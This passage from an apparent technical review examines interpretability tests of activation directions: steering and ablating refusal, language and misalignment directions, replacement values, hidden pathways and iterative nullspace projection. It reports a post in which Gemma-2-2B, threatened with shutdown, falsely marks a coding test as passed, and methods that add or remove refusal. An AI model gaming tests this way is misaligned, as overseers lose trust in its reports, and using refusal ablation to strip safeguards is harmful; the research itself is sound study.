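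This overlap is weak evidence by itself. Only about 1,200 latents appeared in any of the 11 lists, which may be because few are active at that token position. An intervention gives better support. Adding the average of a category's ten highest-ranked latents raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to between 71% and 100%, depending on the category.

The 11 directions led to different kinds of refusal, though. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given in 25 steered responses per direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited a limit on its abilities in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it cited missing information in 76% of refusals, and with most of the safety directions it cited harm in nearly all of them. Counting refusals does not capture these differences. If the behaviour under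 study were refusing because information is missing, few of the 11 directions would be sufficient for it.

Wang and colleagues found a similar many-to-one pattern for safety refusals. They extracted directions by clustering the differences between paired activations, by principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions along which data vary most), and by a related matrix decomposition. In Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction from any of the three methods could both produce and suppress refusal, and using up to five at once added little. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the three methods worked.

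Refusals behaved differently when the model was instructed to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues built directions for these instructed refusals from pairs of refusing and complying responses to the same harmless question. In Llama, control stopped improving after about three clustered directions, yet removing even five did not stop the refusals. In Qwen, removal did change the refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Removing the safety directions had little effect on instructed refusals in either model. The same visible behaviour can therefore depend on a direction in one context but not in another, and testing only one kind of prompt would not reveal this.

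### Doses beyond the ordinary range

Steering at high strength can hide differences between directions. Joad and colleagues also steered Gemma at lower strengths and recorded how often it refused benign prompts. At a strength of 30, the refusal rate ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, and at 60 it ranged from 47% to 100%. All 11 directions reached 88% or more only at 100, the strength used for the main results. Some of the low-strength rates are below the 50% that the model should show with no steering, so the absolute levels may come from a different set of prompts. The rates are still clearly closer together at 100, and the researchers describe the near-identical effects as the high-strength limit of curves that differ at moderate strength.

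The doses of addition and removal can be compared for output language. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used PCA to find a direction that separates two languages in each of seven models. A steering strength of 1 equals the average distance between the two languages along that direction.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, about 89% of the characters in responses to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Steering towards English at layer 18 with a strength of 2 cut this to 0.3%. Steering towards Chinese at the same layer with a strength of 5 raised the share of Chinese characters from almost none to 99.4%. Four larger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, also switched languages completely both ways at some combination of layer and strength.

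Srivastav then ablated the language direction in Qwen 3.5-2B one layer at a time. The share of Chinese characters stayed close to 89% at early and middle layers but fell to 17.6% at layer 24, the last.

Three things differ between these experiments besides the sign of the change:

- **Size:** Srivastav's ablation sets the component to its average over both languages instead of to zero. The sample held equal numbers of sentences in each language, so this average is halfway between them. Ablation therefore moves a typical Chinese activation half the distance to English, while the steering moved it twice the full distance.
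- **Persistence:** Later layers can restore an ablated component, except after the last layer, where none remain.
- **Coverage:** The ablation removes one principal component, and the others may also carry information about the language.

The jump at layer 24 fits the second explanation, because the same half-distance change had little effect at earlier layers but a large one when no layers remained to undo it. The jump does not rule out the third explanation, since Srivastav did not ablate the direction at all layers at once. Srivastav takes the result to mean that the model falls back on English when it loses this component, and declines to call the direction strictly necessary.

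Strong steering can also produce the measured behaviour while disrupting the rest of the model's output. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92% correctly without steering. Moderate steering towards Chinese made it reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions and reduced its accuracy to 80.5%, mainly because some responses no longer contained an answer in a valid format. Strong steering produced Chinese in every response, but none contained a valid answer. Judged only by language, strong steering would have looked like better evidence of sufficiency than moderate steering.

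However, steering can work without an unusually large strength. Steering from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20 switched the language completely at a strength of 1, the ordinary distance between the two languages, and caused little repetition.

### When the added and removed directions are different

Some reported conflicts between the two tests arise because the tests used different directions. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written work, describes experiments on cheating in Gemma-2-2B, which nobody had trained to cheat. In the prompt, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can either attempt an honest solution or set a variable that falsely marks the test as passed.

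Without steering, the model cheated in 26% of 50 responses. Adding a vector for calm and confidence raised the rate to 44%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 4%. A probe was then trained to predict cheating from activations during the response, and its direction was subtracted at every token. Two language models judged the results in three conditions. According to one judge, cheating changed by −10, +3 and +7 percentage points, an average of zero. According to the other, it changed by 0, −30 and +2 points.

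The experiments do not support the author's general conclusion that additive steering changes cheating but suppression does not, because the author never ablated the emotion vector. The added vector and the suppressed direction came from different data and methods. When the author subtracted the emotion vector, cheating fell sharply in this scenario. Subtracting another vector, built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, reduced cheating by 5 to 45 points in most conditions tested.

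The post does illustrate the gap between predicting a behaviour and controlling it, which Marks and Tegmark measured more carefully for truth. Even that conclusion is tentative here, because each suppression condition had only 30 to 50 responses and the judges often disagreed. In the unsteered scenario, one judge put the cheating rate at 80% and the other at 33%, compared with 26% in the main experiment.

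### The route an added vector takes

An added vector can also skip steps that the behaviour normally relies on. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal vectors through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts to find which connections between components carried the difference.

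An attention head's scores determine how much it reads from each token, and its values determine what it copies. Cheng and colleagues steered the model but froze either the scores or the values at what they would have been without steering. Freezing the scores reduced the effect of steering by an average of 8.83%, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Keeping the steering vector out of the inputs to the MLPs reduced it by 45%.

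The difference is clearest in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding the vector made it refuse 97% of harmless requests. It still refused 86% with frozen scores, but only 1% with frozen values.

Part of the reason is that an attention head's output is a weighted average over tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their components along the refusal direction are 3 and 0. The output's component along that direction is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. With the weights reversed, it would be only 0.3, so in an ordinary run it depends on how the head weights the tokens. Adding 3 at both tokens raises it by 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3, and the increase is the same with the weights reversed.

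Real models rescale activations before attention, so the added amount varies somewhat between tokens, but the main point holds. If a behaviour ordinarily requires an attention head to find the harmful part of a request, adding the vector at every token produces the result without that step. The experiment does not show whether ordinary refusal requires that step. Cheng and colleagues traced what the vector changes, and even a complete account of those changes could omit components that matter when the model refuses without the added vector.

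They also compared three vectors for the same layer: a difference of means and two that they trained to change the model's responses. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits shared about 90% of their connections. The circuit for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas a random circuit twice as large carried less than 10%.

A further experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests why such different vectors have such similar effects. They set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero, keeping those with the most influence on refusal, and most of the effect remained. The three vectors shared more of these influential entries than chance would predict, so much of the difference between them lies in entries that contribute little to refusal. This is direct evidence for the many-to-one arrangement, at least among vectors added at the same layer.

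### Dormant pathways

In the cases so far, the intervention acts on parts of the model that may also produce the behaviour in ordinary runs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patching an activation's component along a single direction from one run into another. They showed that this intervention can instead work through a part of the model that is normally inactive.

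Such a patch can change the output only if the direction's component differs between the two runs and changing that component affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. It can be the sum of a disconnected direction, whose component differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, whose component could affect the output but is the same in both runs.

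For example, suppose a network has three hidden units, with values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x for an input x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and that value comes entirely from h₃. The first unit is disconnected, since the output doesn't include h₁, while the second is dormant, since h₂ is part of the output but is always 0.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines only the first two hidden units. The component along v is 1/√2 when x = 1 and 5/√2 when x = 5. Patching the x = 5 component into the x = 1 run adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units.

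| Intervention on the run with x = 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy h₁ from the run with x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy h₂ from the run with x = 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy h₃ from the run with x = 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the component along v from the run with x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ablate the component along v | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Patching along v gives exactly the output for x = 5, although h₃ still has its old value. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and adds half of it to h₂, which changes the output.

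Ablation does not reveal the problem. Removing the component along v changes h₂ to −0.5, which cancels h₃ and makes the output zero for every input. The direction therefore passes both tests, even though neither of the units it combines contributes to the output in ordinary runs. Intervening on h₁ and h₂ separately reveals the problem, because neither change affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in a real language model, again using the task of naming the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John. They used gradient search to find a direction inside an MLP layer that appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found similar directions for factual recall, which may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing weights that do not seem to store it.

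MLP layers are especially prone to this. Their hidden layer has more dimensions than the residual stream it writes to, so many of its directions have no effect on the output and can serve as the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream, such as those for refusal and language, are less vulnerable. In the same task, they found a residual-stream direction for the order of the names and gave further evidence of how the model uses it.

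Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they see these directions as facts about how a network represents information. The small network can be described as computing x − x + x, where it copies the input in more than one way and two of the copies cancel. On this description, the unit h₂ is zero because two signals balance, and patching along v changes one of them.

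Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs. They consider it implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

The reply also challenges Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. They split a direction into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that does not, and they suspect an illusion if patching along the first part alone has a much weaker effect than patching along the whole direction. Wu and colleagues apply this test to (0, 0, 1), the direction of h₃, which everyone agrees is the right one. Its two parts are (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the first part changes it only to 1.8, so the correct direction would be wrongly suspected of being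 an illusion.

That figure depends on leaving the first part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, which they expect to make the discrepancy worse, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy. The output depends on only one direction among the hidden units, (0, 2, 1), and patching along a unit vector in that direction gives 5. The same calculation gives 5 for the illusory direction v, so both directions pass the rescaled test. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and looks less suspicious than the correct direction. The test therefore fails to identify v as the illusory direction in this example, with or without rescaling.

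Wu and colleagues' third objection concerns the evidence from the language model. Patching the directions in the MLP layers produced the predicted change of name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much patching changed the difference between the two names' logits, which can shift substantially without changing the name the model chooses. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. It certainly means that these directions are not sufficient to determine the model's answer.

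The dispute over the name does not affect the problem for causal claims. In ordinary runs, the values of the hidden units always have the form (x, 0, x), so no input can produce the patched values (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on ordinary activations but influences behaviour under an intervention. The paper warns that hidden pathways can undermine claims about how a network ordinarily works, though it treats some of them as harmless.

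A hidden pathway doesn't matter if the aim is only to control the output, since patching along v does that as well as patching h₃. To claim that the network ordinarily uses v, the experimenter also has to check whether the components that carry the effect are active when the behaviour occurs without intervention. In the small network, h₂ is zero in every such run.

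## Why can removing something stop a behaviour that adding it does not produce?

Adding most of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions produced refusal, but removing them did little to stop it. The opposite result, in which removal stops a behaviour but addition does not produce it, has three common explanations. The direction may be one of several things the behaviour requires, as in an AND gate. It may support processing that the model needs for many tasks, including this one. Or the ablation may push activations so far outside their normal range that the model malfunctions, whatever the direction represents.

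Two further experiments help distinguish these explanations. One repeats the ablation on unrelated tasks. The other sets the component to its average value on prompts without the behaviour, rather than zero.

| Explanation | Ablation on unrelated tasks | Using an average instead of zero |
|---|---|---|
| One of several requirements | little harm | behaviour still stops |
| General support | harm | behaviour still stops |
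| Damage from the ablation | usually harm | behaviour returns |

If the direction is one of several requirements for a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour on prompts that already meet the others. Removing the direction may also stop the behaviour because the model cannot handle a value of zero along it, and both explanations can be true of the same direction.

### One of several requirements

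The largest reported gap between the two kinds of test concerns attention heads rather than directions. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) studied three models that process images and text, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models answered questions such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. Each image had a counterpart with the two objects swapped, so the same question had the opposite answer.

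The researchers patched each head's output from the run on one image into the run on its twin. A head's recovery score is the fraction of the gap between the two runs' logit differences that this closes, with 1 meaning that the patch fully restores the first image's answer. They ranked the heads by this score and tested the top k heads in two ways. The necessity test ablated those k heads and left the others intact, while the sufficiency test kept them and ablated all the other heads in the language part of the model. Both used the same measure:

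faithfulness = (F_H − F_∅) / (F_M − F_∅)

Here F is the average logit difference, H is the set of heads left intact, M is the set of all heads, and ∅ is the empty set. A score of 1 means the logit difference matches the full model's, and 0 means it matches that of a model with every head ablated.

| Model | Heads in the language part | Median number removed to bring the score below 0.1 | Share of heads |
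|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 0.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 1.0% |

These are medians over 12 datasets. InternVL needed up to 2.3% on some, and Gemma needed 11.4% on one dataset where its accuracy was no better than chance. In the sufficiency test, the score rose above 0.5 only when 71–100% of the heads remained. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that no small group of heads performs the task alone and that the computation is spread across the model.

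Keeping a few heads and ablating the rest disrupts a model much more than adding something to it while it works normally. In Gemma, patching in the single highest-ranked head gave a recovery score of 1.0, so that head was enough to switch the answer while the rest of the model ran normally. The other heads could still process the question and identify the objects, which were the same for both images. Ablating those heads removes this processing. The 71–100% therefore reflects everything the model needs to answer a question about an image, much of which may be unrelated to left and right.

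The patching results give better evidence of a joint requirement in the other two models. No single head scored above 0.32 in Ministral or 0.26 in InternVL, so switching the answer takes several heads. These heads don't necessarily form an AND gate, because heads whose contributions add up would give the same low scores.

Some heads also push the model towards the wrong answer. On several datasets, ablating Gemma's top head gave a negative score, which means the model favoured the opposite answer. Ablating up to four heads brought the score back to about zero. A component can therefore be necessary partly because it counteracts other components, and how much of it is needed then depends on how strong their effect is.

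### Support for processing in general

A component can also be necessary without carrying the information that determines the answer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, and calculations with dates or clock times.

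Quirke looked for heads with four properties:

- **Necessity:** Ablating the head damages one family of prompts more than the others.
- **Decodability:** A probe can read from the head's activation what kind of computation the prompt requests.
- **Reversibility:** Restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** Moving the activation into a prompt that requests a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

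Clock-time calculations in Qwen2.5-7B show how a head can have the first three properties without the fourth. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest reduction on any other family of prompts was 0.486. Restoring the activation of the most important of the five heads at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer's tokens.

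Quirke then took this head's activation from a prompt about adding times and put it into a matching prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt that required the same computation as the target prompt. Wrong answers in the right format also became more likely. The head's activation evidently affects how the model handles clock-time prompts without specifying whether to add or subtract.

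Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads as repairable at the prompt's tokens, and none of them passed the transfer test. Moving their activations had almost no effect, lowered the score, or did no more than the controls. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt family.

The heads may still contain a transferable computation despite these failures. As a check on the method, Quirke added a vector known to carry a task to prompts that left the task unstated, and Qwen's success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. Transfer between an addition prompt and a subtraction prompt also has to override an explicit instruction, so it may fail even if the activation contains the right information.

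One of Quirke's experiments tested a direction, the difference between Qwen's average residual streams for (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A probe can easily tell the two operations apart along this direction. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% each way with 95% confidence. One way, adding it barely changed the output. The direction failed this sufficiency test, but the necessity results were for heads, so this is not an example of a direction that is necessary but insufficient.

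### Necessity without specificity

If a component supports general processing, removing it should also harm other tasks. In Quirke's screening test, one late attention head in Qwen seemed to matter mainly for arithmetic, but wider tests of the model's written answers showed that removing it harmed other tasks too. Whether a component looks specialised can therefore depend on which tasks the experimenter compares.

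*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this across six tasks and five models. It separates necessity from specificity, which is whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The necessity score subtracts the effect of removing a random set of other components, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / original accuracy

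The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

Suppose a model's accuracy on a task is 90%. It falls to 30% without the task's own circuit, to 80% without a random set, and to an average of 32% without the circuits for other tasks. The necessity score is high, at (80 − 30)/90 ≈ 0.56, but the specificity gap is only (90 − 30) − (90 − 32) = 2 percentage points, because removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm on average.

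The real results were close to this example when the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The average gap was 0.7 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The circuits shared so many of the large components that these were poor evidence of anything specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was an exception. When researchers compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components exclusive to addition's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

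Neuron circuits were more specific but less stable. With the main settings, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Removing these recurring neurons can show that a task depends on them without showing how the model handles any one prompt.

A further test in Gemma-2-2B used sparse autoencoder latents, which are directions. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and none for whole components. This supports testing directions separately instead of assuming that they are as unspecific as the layers that contain them. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction barely worsened Llama-3 8B's predictions on harmless text, so the fall in refusals was not a symptom of general failure.

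### Damage from the ablation itself

An ablation replaces one value with another, and the new value can itself disrupt the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects. Deletion removes information the model was using about the prompt. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A necessity test is meant to measure the effect of deletion, but the loss of behaviour it records includes both effects.

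Setting a direction's component to zero causes spoofing when zero is an unusual value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from the origin, so a component of zero need not mean that the concept is absent. They correct directional ablation by adding back the average component on prompts without the behaviour. For r of length one, the corrected version is

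x′ = x − (r·x)r + (r·μ₋)r

where μ₋ is the average activation on those prompts. The function is called affine because it includes a constant term, (r·μ₋)r, as well as terms that depend on x.

Suppose the component along r averages 52 on prompts with a behaviour and 50 on prompts without it. The two groups differ by 2 but share an offset of 50. On a typical prompt with the behaviour, directional ablation moves the component from 52 to 0, which is 26 times the distance between the groups. The corrected ablation moves it from 52 to 50.

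The larger move also affects information in directions other than r, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose the part of an activation perpendicular to r has length 10 and its component along r is 50. The whole vector then has length √(50² + 10²) ≈ 51. Ablation removes the component along r and shortens the vector to 10, so after rescaling, everything perpendicular to r is about 5.1 times as large as it would have been without ablation. Later layers then receive far stronger signals than any in training.

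Ablation can make a direction look necessary for a behaviour when it is not, because setting the activation to zero also removes its baseline offset. For example, the activation along a direction might be 50 on prompts without the concept and 52 on prompts with it. If the difference does not affect the behaviour, but the model cannot write coherent text without the offset, ablation stops the behaviour along with everything else. Adding 2 to the activation on a prompt at 50 has no effect, so the direction looks necessary but not sufficient. Only a corrected ablation, which removes the difference but keeps the offset, reveals the mistake, because the behaviour remains.

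Marshall and colleagues saw damage of this kind in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model that is not a transformer. Ablating the refusal direction made the model produce meaningless characters, while the corrected version of ablation left its text coherent. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues' results show that many transformers tolerate plain ablation. Because models differ in this way, the offset has to be measured for each model and direction.

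Ablating a random direction does not rule out the possibility that removing an offset damages the model. When Jalal-Kamali ablated a random direction in Llama-3.3-70B, the number of clarifying questions fell only from 21 to 19 on one half of the prompts and stayed at 23 on the other. But an activation usually has a very small component along a random direction. At layer 40, where activations have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1, that component is typically 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13. Removing so little cannot show what would happen if the model lost a large offset.

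### Choosing a replacement value

Besides zero, the usual replacements are an average, a value from another prompt (resampling) and a constant chosen to do the least harm (optimal ablation). They can give very different values for the same component. In the example with averages of 50 and 52, and equal numbers of prompts with and without the behaviour, the choices are:

| Replacement | New component along r |
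|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Average over all prompts | 51 |
| Average over prompts without the behaviour | 50 |
| Average over prompts with the behaviour | 52 |
| Resampling | the value from a randomly chosen prompt, usually near 50 or 52 |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that changes the model's outputs least |

Replacing the component with its average over prompts that all show the behaviour leaves it at 52, so this removes nothing that distinguishes those prompts from others. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the general rule that averaging and resampling delete information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve information that is the same in all of them. This helps keep an offset or ordinary grammar in place, but it also makes the claim depend on the choice of reference prompts.

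Setting the component to its average over both groups can also leave the result unclear. At 51, the component is halfway between the groups, as in Srivastav's ablation of the language direction. A behaviour that continues at 51 may still stop at 50.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant a that minimises the average difference between the altered and original models' outputs:

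a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the original output for prompt X, M(X, a) is the output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average value. They prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss for randomly chosen values is an average of the losses for different constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

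They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from averaging and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. About 89% of the loss from zero ablation therefore came from the inserted value rather than the deleted information. Optimal ablation may still cause some spoofing, because later layers may treat any constant as information about the prompt.

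The constant also depends on the prompts used to choose it. If a model refuses every prompt in the set, a constant that keeps it refusing will barely change its behaviour, and the refusal direction will look unimportant even if refusal depends on it entirely. Including prompts that the model answers prevents this, because if the model uses the direction to tell the two groups apart, a single constant must give the wrong result for one of them.

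The choice of replacement value does not always change the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* mainly uses zero ablation, and its conclusions held when the researchers repeated the experiments with averages. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the effects of removing the components that supported a prediction differed by at most seven percentage points between zeros, averages and resampled values. Those tests counted correct answers or unchanged predictions, whereas Li and Janson measured loss. A count can hide large differences between methods, because it stays the same however much further damage is done once an answer is wrong.

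Tests that keep a few components and replace everything else are far more sensitive to the choice of replacement. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest was set to zero and in only 3% when it was resampled, partly because zeroing also removed components that opposed the prediction. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing required keeping more components than averaging did. It attributes this to zeros from irrelevant components disturbing the relevant ones in later layers. Since zeroing can overstate or understate how well the kept components work, the 71–100% in the vision-language study, which used averages, might have been higher or lower with another replacement.

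### Ablating and transplanting a misalignment direction

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested directions in Qwen2.5-32B by both removing and adding them. It computed these directions as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned responses, and measured the percentage of all responses that another language model judged both coherent and misaligned.

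Ablating such a direction in one model cut misaligned responses from 21.4% to 9.8%. Adding another such direction to a different model raised them from 0.55% to 3.55%. Because the models and directions differed, these results don't show that misalignment depends on a direction that can barely produce it.

| | Ablation | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice | base model without fine-tuning |
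| Source of the direction | the same model's responses | a chat model fine-tuned on insecure code |
| Misaligned responses before | 21.4% | 0.55% |
| Misaligned responses after | 9.8% | 3.55% |
| With a random direction | about 22% | 0.90% |

The medical and code directions are not interchangeable. Their cosine similarity was only 0.27 after the researchers adjusted for the uneven spread of activations, and ablating the code direction from the medical model did not reduce misalignment. The transplant therefore provides little evidence about whether the medical direction is sufficient. When Drake and Eberstadt added the medical direction to the base model, the effect was modest and clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength. Adding it to the chat model fine-tuned on good medical advice, which gave misaligned responses only 1% of the time, would match the ablation more closely.

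The effect of adding a direction depends on the model that receives it. The code direction produced no misaligned responses in 800 attempts when added to the original chat model, although it did produce them in the base model. The chat model may lack something else the behaviour requires, or something in it may block the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt also suggest, but did not test, that the direction may include features specific to the fine-tuned model it came from.

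Another vector came from the original chat model's responses to instructions to be evil or ethical. Adding it to that model raised misaligned responses from 0% to 11.5%. Ablating it from the medical model at the chosen layer gave a rate of 27.3%, compared with 21.0% without ablation and 10.1% after ablating the medical model's own direction. The vector could therefore produce misalignment in the chat model, but the medical model's misalignment did not depend on it. The removal test was limited because the chosen layer was the last, so no later layers could respond to the change.

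Ablating the same vector at every layer lowered the rate to 7.6% because the model stopped writing coherent answers, and incoherent answers do not count as misaligned. Only 26% of the responses were coherent prose, and about 29% of those were misaligned, almost the same as the 29.5% in a run of the medical model without ablation. The drop therefore does not show that the vector was necessary. The fall to 9.8% after ablating the medical model's own direction is better evidence of necessity, since the responses remained about as coherent as those in the control.

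## Does ablating a direction remove the concept?

Directional ablation removes one direction, but other directions may carry the same information. If the behaviour survives, the model may be using those other directions.

### A concept stored twice

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let y be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose a layer stores y in two coordinates, so that the activation is h = (y, y). A probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe now gives the same output for every prompt, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate without error.

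Ablating the first coordinate leaves y in the second. The behaviour still stops if later layers use the first coordinate, but it continues if they use the second, even though it depends entirely on y.

Jiang recommends a refit check, which means training a new probe on the ablated activations, with the same layer and procedure as the original probe. If the new probe is about as accurate as the original, the ablation did not remove the concept.

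| | New probe still reads the concept | New probe is at chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour stops** | it depends on the ablated direction, but may not need the concept as such | it depends on the concept at this layer, or on something removed with it |
| **Behaviour continues** | it does not need this direction, but may need the concept | it does not need a linearly readable form of the concept at this layer |

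Jiang concludes that ablating a single probe direction is not a necessity test. This is right for claims about a concept but too strong for claims about a direction. A model that reads only the first coordinate needs that coordinate, even if other coordinates carry copies of the same information.

### The refit check in small networks

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that have an exact answer at every position in a sequence:

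- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Permutation:** the current order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations, with six possibilities.
- **Bracket depth:** how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

The 60 networks each had four layers and 128 dimensions. They came in five designs: a transformer; Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention; and the LSTM and GRU, which are older recurrent designs. Each design had four training runs per task.

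In each of 60 networks, Jiang trained a probe to predict the current answer, ablated the probe's direction, and then trained a new probe. The new probe's accuracy matched the original's at 1.000 for the transformer on bracket depth, and was 0.988 compared with 0.987 for Mamba on parity. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 networks, and changed substantially in only one of the other two. Accuracy still recovered when Jiang removed all the directions the first probe had used, including all ten for bracket depth.

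The effect on the networks' own answers varied by task. On bracket depth, removing one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, even though the answer was as readable as before. On parity and permutation, the loss was only 0–4.9%. However, an appendix reports that removing a single direction reduced parity accuracy by 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The paper does not reconcile these figures.

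### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction is not enough, an obvious next step is to keep removing directions until no probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a yes-or-no concept, this means ablating the classifier's weight vector.
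3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations. Its direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Ablate all the collected directions together.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. A linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds reduced this to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%.

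### Erasing a subspace from a running network

Jiang applied INLP at the first layer where the answer was about as readable as it ever became, with a limit of 100 directions. The next step was to ablate the whole collected subspace while the network ran and compute

relative drop = (original accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a network falls from 100% to 52% on parity, where chance is 50%, the relative drop is 48/50 = 0.96.

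Removing many directions can harm a network regardless of what they represent. Removing k random directions from a 128-dimensional activation removes k/128 of its squared length on average, so removing 100 directions removes 78%. Jiang therefore compared each erasure with the removal of a random subspace of the same dimension.

| Task | Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop for a random subspace |
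|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutation | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
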